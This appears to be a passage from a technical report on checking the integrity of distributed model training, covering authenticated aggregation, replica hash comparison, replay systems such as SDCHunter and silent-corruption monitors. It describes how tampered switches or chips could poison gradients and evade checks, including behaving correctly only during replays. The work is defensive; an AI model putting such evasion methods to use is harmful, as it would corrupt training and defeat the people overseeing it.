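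The floating-point version can also hide a switch's mistake. All the workers multiply their values for a given entry by the same secret factor, so if a switch leaves one worker out or counts it twice, the result still decrypts to a plausible sum. With integers, the pads would not cancel, and the result would be meaningless.

### Errors in data the attacker cannot read

Encryption stops the switch from reading the gradients, but it may not prevent a targeted attack, because an attacker may not need to read a number to change it usefully. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Escudero and colleagues, 2025) studied servers that jointly train a model on data split into secret shares, so that no server can read it. Many such systems assume that every server follows the protocol. A server that breaks the protocol can add an error of its choice to the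 result of a multiplication without learning either factor.

Logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, shows why this matters. The gradient for one example is

(prediction − label) × input

If the attacker adds 1 to the prediction for an example labeled 1, the gradient is the same as if the label had been 0, so the attacker has in effect planted a false label in data it cannot read. Jagielski and colleagues combine such errors to shift gradients, scale them or set them to zero. In simulations on unencrypted numbers, they used these methods to poison models and extract private training data. They consider the risk of detection essentially zero.

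A switch in an encrypted all-reduce has fewer ways to tamper, because the workers have already computed the gradients. With HEAR's integer encryption, it can usefully only add a fixed vector to the sum. That may still be enough for an attacker who has prepared the vector and knows the scaling factor and the order of the parameters.

### Tags that a switch can add

Chrapek and colleagues describe an add-on that would detect such changes, a homomorphic authentication code. For each encrypted value c, the worker also sends a tag

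t = (s − c) / Z, modulo a prime p

where s is a fresh secret number and Z is a secret that all the workers share. The switch adds the values and the tags separately. The workers then check that the total of the values plus Z times the total of the tags equals the total of the s's.

In the example, the encrypted values are 12, 11 and 9. If Z is 3 and the s's are 18, 23 and 24, the tags are 2, 4 and 5. The values total 32 and the tags total 11, so 32 + 3 × 11 = 65, which matches the total of the s's. If the switch adds 1 to the total of the values, the left side becomes 66 and no longer matches. To hide the change, the switch would have to lower the total of the tags by 1/Z, but it doesn't have Z. Leaving a worker out also fails, because the left side is then short by that worker's s.

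With a 64-bit prime, the tags can add more than 200% to the size of the messages. Chrapek and colleagues know of no scheme that produces such tags for floating-point numbers.

Combining the two ideas would add much less overhead. Each worker could compute one linear checksum for a chunk of a million entries, add a fresh secret pad to it and send the result through the switch as one more number. The pad would hide the checksum and reveal whether the switch had left out a worker or counted one twice, so the checksums would no longer need a separate path. The switch would have to add numbers of about 64 bits, or handle them in pieces. Chrapek and colleagues did not test this variant.

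### Wrong sums without an attacker

In-network aggregation can also return a wrong sum when every device is healthy. In *VeriNC*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that takes a description of a protocol and explores the possible orders of events, including lost and delayed packets. They modelled nine systems that compute inside the network, and seven broke at least one of their own rules. The seven include SwitchML, ATP and NetReduce, the three systems for adding gradients that the paper examines in detail.

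SwitchML's fault comes from reusing memory. The switch has a limited number of slots for running totals. If there are eight, packets 0 and 8 share a slot. The fault needs this sequence of events:

1. A worker sends packet 0, but the reply is slow, so it sends the packet again.
2. The reply arrives. The worker moves on to packet 4, and all the workers finish it.
3. The slot is now free for packet 8.
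4. The second copy of packet 0 finally reaches the switch, which adds its old numbers to the sum for packet 8.

Bai and colleagues reproduced this with SwitchML's real code by deliberately delaying packets, so an attacker who controls an ordinary switch could corrupt a sum just by holding a packet back. The error cannot happen if the network delivers packets in order, and storing a sequence number with each slot would fix it. A packet checksum or authentication code would not detect the error, because every packet is genuine and unaltered, but a linear checksum would.

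The faults in the other two systems leave training stuck or waste memory. ATP can leave a slot in the switch permanently occupied, and NetReduce can resend the same packet forever after losing it once. Both systems' developers acknowledged the problems.

Song, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Argo*, checked the programs that run on the switches and found ten bugs in five systems, two of them in ATP. In one, a setting above its intended range made the switch wait for a condition that could never be met, so it added up 40 packets and never sent a result. In the other, lost packets made the switch's count of finished sums differ from the number the workers had requested. A checksum cannot help when no sum arrives, but a stalled run is easy to notice.

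Both tools check a design or a program, so they can't show whether a switch's chip has been altered to do something else. Even if the protocol has been proved correct, each sum still needs to be checked.

### Where the weights are kept

Secret weights protect the sum only from components that cannot read them. All the workers that add the same slice of the gradient need the same weights, so 128 chips in the illustrative cluster would hold each set. A leak from any one of those chips would let an attacker defeat the check for that slice.

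| Where the weights are | What could read them | Tampering the check can still catch |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | The accelerator; the network card, if it can read beyond its buffer | Switches, and cards confined to their buffers |
| The server's main memory | The processor and its software; the network card, if the server does not restrict it | The same |
| Network card | The card | Switches |
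| Protected area of a processor | The processor's own hardware; attackers who can exploit leaks from it | Switches and cards, even with a dishonest system administrator |
| Nowhere until the sum has arrived | Nothing, at the time of the addition | Switches and cards |

HEAR takes the fourth approach. It keeps its keys in a secure environment, such as a processor's protected area, and treats network cards and routers as untrusted. If the network card computed the checksums, which would be convenient because the data already passes through it, an altered card could change a gradient and then compute a matching checksum.

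The last option needs no secrecy. The workers wait until all of them have the sum, then draw the weights at random and compute the checksums, so a switch can't design an error around the weights in time. The protocol by Gorbunov and colleagues follows the same order and uses hashes to fix each result in advance. The workers must keep their original gradients until the check is over. All-reduce often overwrites the gradients with the sum to save memory, so the workers may need room for one more copy.

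Wherever the weights are placed, the check cannot detect an altered accelerator that sends a false gradient with a matching checksum. Suppose worker 2's true gradient is (3, 1), but it sends (3, 4) and reports the matching checksum, 26. The checksums total 78, which matches the sum (9, 12), so the check correctly passes, because the switch did add the numbers it received.

In a ring, the accelerators also do the adding, so an altered accelerator can insert an error e into a partial sum and report r · gᵢ + r · e as its checksum. The result is the same as if its gradient had been gᵢ + e, so no checksum of the sum can distinguish the two cases. Detecting the tampering would require recomputing that accelerator's gradient. An altered accelerator can also add correctly, pass the check, and then write false weights into its own copy of the model. Hashes of the weights might reveal this error.

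## What does comparing model replicas reveal?

Healthy replicas start with the same parameters and apply the same gradient sum, so their weights should be identical after every step. Comparing the weights is therefore a simple test for a chip that writes false weights into its own copy of the model.

Rounding can change the sum, but every worker receives the same finished sum, so healthy replicas still match to the last bit.

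Engineers can compare the replicas without sending the weights. Each chip hashes its weights, and changing even one bit produces a completely different hash, so the comparison needs no tolerance. In the illustrative cluster of 128 replicas with 128 chips each, a chip compares its hash with those of the 127 other chips that hold the same slice of the model. At 32 bytes per hash, that is about four kilobytes for each slice.

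### Which changes show

In the four-worker ring described earlier, the true values for entry 1 are 1, 2, 3 and 3, which add up to 9. Suppose the matching weight is 5.0 and the learning rate is 0.4. The correct update is then 0.4 × 9/4 = 0.9, and the new weight is 4.1. With a false sum of 19, the new weight would be 3.1.

| Tampering | New weight at A, B, C, D | Hashes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1, 4.1, 4.1, 4.1 | Match |
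| B sends 12 instead of its own 2 | 3.1, 3.1, 3.1, 3.1 | Match |
| C adds 10 too much to the partial sum | 3.1, 3.1, 3.1, 3.1 | Match |
| An aggregating switch returns 19 to everyone | 3.1, 3.1, 3.1, 3.1 | Match |
| An aggregating switch returns 19 to B only | 4.1, 3.1, 4.1, 4.1 | Differ |
| D finishes the sum correctly but passes on 19 | 3.1, 3.1, 3.1, 4.1 | Differ |
| A receives 9 but passes on 19 | 4.1, 3.1, 3.1, 4.1 | Differ |
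| B receives 9 but writes the weight for 19 | 4.1, 3.1, 4.1, 4.1 | Differ |

The replicas' hashes still match after a false gradient, an error in a partial sum, or a switch sending every worker the same false total. In each case, the error enters before the workers receive the sum, so they all correctly apply the same wrong number. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) object to an earlier proposal for catching hardware faults by comparing checksums of the replicas' parameters and optimizer state, because if a fault corrupts a gradient calculation, aggregation spreads the error to every replica and the checksums still agree.

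The hashes differ only if the error reaches some replicas and not others. Even then, the replica that stands out may be the correct one. If D passes on 19, the other three replicas have the false weight, and a system that trusted the majority would overwrite D's correct copy. If A passes on 19, the replicas split two against two.

Hashing each chunk of the model separately helps locate the error. The finished sum for entry 1 travels from D to A to B to C. If D and A have one value and B and C have another, the value changed at A, at B or in the network between them.

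By the time engineers find a mismatch, the error has probably spread. If B has a false weight, it computes its next gradient with a slightly different model, and that gradient is added to the sum that every replica uses. Correcting B's weight does not remove the error from the other replicas, so the safe response is to return to a checkpoint from before the first mismatch. If engineers compare hashes every 100 steps, an altered chip could use false weights in between and restore the correct ones before the next check. Checking at random steps would make this harder.

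An altered accelerator could also report a false hash, for example by waiting for the other replicas' hashes and copying one. Mixing a fresh random number and the worker's identity into each hash prevents copying, and the other replicas can still calculate what each worker should report. A chip that secretly kept a correct copy of its weights could still pass, but it would need extra memory.

### Poolside's hash checks

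Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes periodically hashing the weights of all replicas during training to check that they are bit-identical, mainly to catch faulty GPUs. Poolside, which builds coding models, trained the 225.8-billion-parameter M.1 on 6,144 GPUs and the 33.4-billion-parameter XS.2 on 2,048.

During one run, Poolside traced silently corrupted arithmetic to a single machine. The corruption showed up in the global gradient norm (the length of the combined gradient), which peaked at about a million. In earlier runs, the machine had shown only subtle symptoms, which Poolside attributes to smaller activations. After Poolside isolated the machine, training continued through a short correction period. False gradients alone would have left the replica hashes equal, so a hash check could catch such a machine only if it also made errors in its own update or in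 passing on finished sums.

The choice of optimizer affects how much arithmetic the hashes cover. Poolside uses Muon, which orthogonalises each update through a series of matrix multiplications. Each replica repeats this work, which gives a faulty chip more chances to make its replica differ than a simpler optimizer would. Muon also has more steps that can give slightly different results on healthy chips. The hash checks exposed several of these steps, and Poolside fixed them by forcing the relevant programs to use deterministic algorithms.

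The checks also caught software bugs. In one case, the program that saves checkpoints converted two optimizer settings to 64-bit numbers in the first replica while the others kept 32-bit ones, and the replicas drifted apart very slowly. An attacker's small change to one replica's update would have looked much the same, so a team that uses hashes for security would have to investigate every such drift instead of assuming a bug.

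Comparing hashes checks the update only if at least two replicas calculate it independently. Under the fully sharded scheme that Meta used for Llama 3, one chip calculates each parameter's new value, so the copies match even if that value is wrong. Poolside shards each replica over a group of chips, but it keeps several complete groups and compares them. This takes more memory, because each group holds its own optimizer state.

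Checkpoints are another weak point. Poolside saves them from a single replica, and after a restart one replica reads the checkpoint and broadcasts the weights to the others. If an altered chip in that replica changes a weight before the save or during the broadcast, every replica starts with the same wrong value, so their hashes match from then on. Engineers could prevent this by comparing the replicas just before each save, storing the agreed hash with the checkpoint, and having every replica check the weights it receives against that hash.

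### Does re-synchronising repair the model?

Some methods let replicas drift and then bring them back together. *Identifying and Mitigating Errors in Gradient Aggregation of Distributed Data Parallel Training* (ICML 2026) addresses silent hardware or network errors that make workers update their models inconsistently. Its method, PAFT, periodically re-synchronises the parameters, and does so more often the further the replicas have drifted apart. It overlaps this communication with training to save time. In experiments with the image classifier ResNet and the language models GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, training recovered from many aggregation errors.

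Re-synchronising guarantees that the replicas agree, but not that their weights are correct. Suppose A passes on 19, so that A and D have the weight 4.1 while B and C have 3.1. Averaging the replicas gives 3.6 everywhere, copying A's weights to the others gives the correct 4.1, and copying B's gives 3.1. The hashes match in all three cases.

For random faults, agreement between replicas is often good enough, because small errors point in different directions and later gradients correct much of the damage. But averaging can spread a deliberate change. If one of 128 replicas shifts a weight by δ and the system averages all the replicas, the weight shifts by δ/128 in every copy. After 128 repetitions, every copy has the full shift, unless honest gradients oppose it. A hash comparison would expose the altered replica before the averaging but not afterwards, because the copies then match.

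PAFT's adjustable schedule has a related weakness. A false gradient reaches all the replicas equally and causes no drift, so a system that measures drift would detect no fault and synchronise less often.

*Distributed Training under Packet Loss* (2025) shows how much such methods rely on packet loss being random. It simulates a network that randomly drops pieces of the gradients and weights, leaving workers with stale values. Its framework keeps the aggregate correct on average and limits how far the replicas drift apart. A switch that chose which packets to drop could skew the losses in one direction, and the aggregate would then no longer be correct on average.

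### Replaying a batch on two halves of the cluster

Replicas normally train on different batches, so nobody can check one replica's gradient against another's. Zheng and colleagues built SDCHunter, ByteDance's system for finding faulty GPUs, to provide that comparison after something has gone wrong. It applies redundant computation for a short period instead of throughout training. When engineers notice a loss spike or an unexplained crash, it works as follows:

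1. The system reloads a recent checkpoint, splits the replicas into two halves, and gives both halves the batches from the original run.
2. The chips hash the activations and error signals that pass between pipeline stages, and the system compares the two halves.
3. If a replica in one half disagrees with its counterpart in the other, a third copy on spare machines shows which one is wrong.
4. The engineers remove the machines of the faulty replica and resume training from the last verified checkpoint.
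5. Separately, the suspect group and a healthy one repeat the faulty step while the system hashes every intermediate result. The first mismatch identifies the calculation that failed and the GPU that ran it.

The first stage replays fewer than 100 steps, and training resumes within an hour. Zheng and colleagues report that SDCHunter has handled 40 incidents of silent corruption in production and cut the time needed to find the faulty GPU from days to under an hour.

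This comparison catches false gradients that weight hashes miss. If a chip corrupts an activation, the wrong value passes to the next pipeline stage and changes the hash there. A chip that altered only its finished weight gradient, after the error signals had passed through, would leave that step's hashes unchanged. But its half of the cluster would apply a different update, so all the replicas in that half should mismatch in the next step, which would reveal the tampering but not which chip did it.

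Finer hashing locates a fault more precisely but costs much more, as Zheng and colleagues' measurements show.

| Where the system takes hashes | Added running time | Coverage | What it can locate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication between chips | 4.3% | 5.65% | The GPU |
| Each layer | 36.6% | 22.6% | The GPU and, in part, the calculation |
| Each calculation on the GPU | 683.9% | 73.8% | The GPU, the calculation and the tensor |

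The first option can catch most faults despite its low coverage, because a wrong intermediate value usually changes a later one that the system hashes. In tests on 128 and 512 GPUs with models of 50 and 150 billion parameters, SDCHunter added less than 4% to the running time.

### Making training deterministic

Comparing hashes of the weights requires only that each replica apply the summed gradients in the same way. Replay requires healthy hardware to reproduce the entire calculation, including the gradients and the all-reduce.

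Ordinary training does not reliably give the same result each time. GPUs run thousands of operations at once, and some programs add numbers in whatever order they become ready, which affects rounding. NCCL, the communication library, can also change the order of addition if a network card fails or a link slows down. Zheng and colleagues ran the same training job over five network layouts, and the loss differed noticeably between them. Changing the number of GPUs from 64 to 128 made a larger difference than a faulty GPU did.

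To remove these differences, ByteDance fixes the random seeds and the choice of GPU programs, and rewrites programs whose results depend on timing. It also locks the all-reduce algorithm and the number of communication channels. Random choices such as the order of the data remain, but the system can reproduce them exactly.

ByteDance keeps these settings on throughout production training, so a replay follows the same steps as the original run. Step time changed by less than 0.01%, which makes exact comparison practical, and debugging time fell by 70%. The rewriting takes considerable engineering effort, though, and any operation the engineers overlook causes mismatches that look like corruption.

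### What the faulty GPUs looked like

Zheng and colleagues found 13 of their 23 defective GPUs during live training and the other 10 in offline tests that used real workloads. Only a quarter of the faults appeared before the GPUs entered service. Another quarter appeared within two months, a tenth within six months, and 40% after about a year. Memory error codes, temperatures and clock speeds did not reveal the faults.

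Some GPUs failed only on numbers in certain ranges, and in one of them the typical error was below 0.001. Four GPUs with faulty matrix multiplication did 16-bit arithmetic correctly but made errors in 32-bit or 64-bit calculations, and two of them also made errors in 8-bit integer calculations. Most of the work in a large training run uses 16-bit numbers, but Poolside, for example, keeps its master weights in 32 bits. A fault like this could therefore affect the weight update, where weight hashes would catch it.

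In tests on recorded production incidents, SDCHunter detected every confirmed faulty GPU, compared with 30% for the standard hardware diagnostics and 25% for monitoring the loss and gradient norm. These figures exclude faulty GPUs that nobody had confirmed. Injected errors give a more independent test.

| Method | Injected faults found | Average delay in steps | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|
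| Loss | 16% | 127 | 0% |
| Gradient norm | 17% | 109 | 0% |
| Limits on the optimizer's stored values | 33% | 25 | 1% |
| SDCHunter | 91% | 3 | 3.9% |
| Saving and comparing every tensor | 100% | 0 | Over 1,000% |

### Watching the loss and the gradients

Monitoring is popular because it adds almost no overhead, but real corruption is often too small for it to detect. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service because of silent corruption. They trained the same model on each machine and on a healthy counterpart, using deterministic software so that any difference came from the fault.

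Giving both machines the same weights before each step made it possible to measure the gradient error from that step alone. The maximum error was 5.1% of the length of the true gradient on the worst of the 15 machines and 0.8% on the median machine. When the weights were not synchronized, they drifted steadily apart during pretraining, yet the loss curves were nearly identical.

The drift was about as fast on machines with rare errors as on those with frequent ones. Ma and colleagues conclude that a small error sets training on a different path and that the shape of the loss surface then drives most of the drift. The final models were usually no worse. After fine-tuning on question-answering tasks, models from faulty machines disagreed with the healthy machine's model about as often as a model trained with a different random seed did. On one faulty machine, however, the loss spiked near the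 end of one fine-tuning run, and the resulting model answered none of the test questions correctly.

To test the limits of monitoring, Zheng and colleagues changed 10% of the tensor values by 1% or 10% during training. The loss initially differed from that of an unmodified run by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training continued. On a faulty GPU, errors in the tensors appeared well before any difference in the loss.

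Altenbernd and colleagues designed a monitor for faults that do serious harm. They flipped bits in matrix multiplications while training models of 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters on one GPU. Almost all the damage came from errors in the exponent, which sets a number's scale. Faults in the gradient calculation did far more harm than faults in the forward pass.

Their monitor tracks R, the typical size of the update in whichever group of parameters is changing most. It raises an alarm when the change in R from one step to the next exceeds

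μ / (α · √ΔG)

where μ is the average change during the warm-up period, ΔG is the rise in the gradient norm, and α sets the sensitivity. With α = 0.05 and a rise of 1, the change in R has to be 20 times the average. After an alarm, the system recomputes the step.

The monitor added about 1% to the running time. In the 60-million-parameter model, injected faults raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61, and recomputing the flagged steps brought it back to 3.50. The larger models recovered in the same way. The injected faults did not recur during recomputation, but Altenbernd and colleagues acknowledge that faults could recur in practice.

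They also found that one chip can waste the work of all the others. If it produces a gradient value so large that the total norm becomes infinite, ordinary gradient clipping divides by infinity and sets the entire gradient to zero, so every replica takes a step based only on past gradients. Their monitor also flags any norm that is not finite.

A poisoned training sequence would be much harder to notice. If noise dominates each sequence's gradient, replacing one of a replica's eight sequences with a poisoned one changes the replica's gradient by about half its length, roughly ten times the worst error that Ma and colleagues measured. But the new gradient is about as long as the old one, so checking the norm would not reveal the change.

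Comparing the workers with one another adds little here. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Inconsistency in Data-Parallel Full Fine-Tuning*, propose three measures of how much workers disagree: the spread of their losses, the spread of their gradient norms, and the average cosine similarity between their gradients (1 if two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular). They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on eight accelerators and gave the workers increasingly different random seeds. The spread of losses and gradient norms grew even though the experiment included no faulty hardware or false gradients. Ordinary differences in data order therefore move these measures, and an attacker could hide within that variation.

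### Field results from AEGIS

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on AEGIS, another ByteDance system, which ran throughout 35 million GPU-hours of training. It found 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 faulty GPUs, or about one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. Only three of them caused visible failures. AEGIS added 0.86% to the running time. It checks matrix multiplications with checksums and compares results that the GPU already calculates twice to save memory. Other checks found one faulty GPU that AEGIS had missed. Lei and colleagues saw no corruption from communication, which they attribute to the error-detecting codes on network links. Those codes would not stop a switch that changed data deliberately.

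### Tampering that stops during a replay

Exact comparisons detect deliberate changes as well as they detect faults. Replaying the real workload also helps, because a circuit triggered by a pattern in the training data would stay inactive in a generic stress test. AEGIS's comparison is less effective against deliberate changes because the same chip does both calculations, so an altered chip that makes the same change each time would pass.

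SDCHunter starts a replay only after an anomaly, and a targeted change is designed to avoid causing one. Engineers could schedule replays at random instead. The system also assumes that at least one copy is healthy and that faulty GPUs are rare and independent. Zheng and colleagues note that consensus fails if every copy is corrupted in the same way, as identical alterations from one factory would cause. Their fallback is to use machines known to be good, but someone would first have to suspect the whole cluster.

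Even ordinary faults sometimes fail to appear during checks. On one of Ma and colleagues' machines, errors were rare when the software stopped to compare results after every part of the model, but appeared at every step when it compared once per step. Heavy monitoring also lowered the error rates of two GPUs at ByteDance. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on a faulty GPU, and only one run went wrong. Repeating the replay eventually catches such faults, because the hardware has no means of detecting a test.

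A deliberately altered chip might send false gradients in the live run and correct ones in the replay. It could be programmed to respond to any of three signs of a replay, which begins by reloading a checkpoint, uses half as many workers in the all-reduce, and repeats batches that the chip may already have processed. Both halves of the cluster would then produce the same correct results in the replay, and SDCHunter would not flag the chip.

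Engineers could catch this by saving a hash of every gradient during the live run and comparing the replayed gradients with those hashes. In the illustrative cluster, the hashes would take about half a megabyte per step. The comparison would expose a chip that sent a false gradient in the live run and computed correctly in the replay, but not one that repeated the same false gradient, so a different chip should do the replay.

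Ma and colleagues suggest training an extra "shadow" replica alongside the others. In each step, the shadow picks one replica, repeats its calculation on the same data, and compares the gradients during the all-reduce. This avoids the problem of a recognisable test, because the chosen replica is doing an ordinary training step and nothing in its own work reveals that it is being checked. One shadow for 128 replicas adds less than 1% to the computation and checks each replica about once every 128 steps, the same rate as one validator per step in the protocol by Gorbunov and colleagues.

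As with other redundant computation, the comparison has to cover the gradient that entered the sum. If the cluster adds integers, linear checksums with weights drawn after the sum has arrived can ensure this. If the other workers are honest, an altered worker can pass the checksum test only by reporting the checksum of the false gradient it sent, which would differ from the checksum of the shadow's recomputed gradient.

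The shadow's chips must have the same design as the others for the results to match exactly. Buying them through a separate supply route would protect against tampering with the main shipment, but not against tampering with the design itself.
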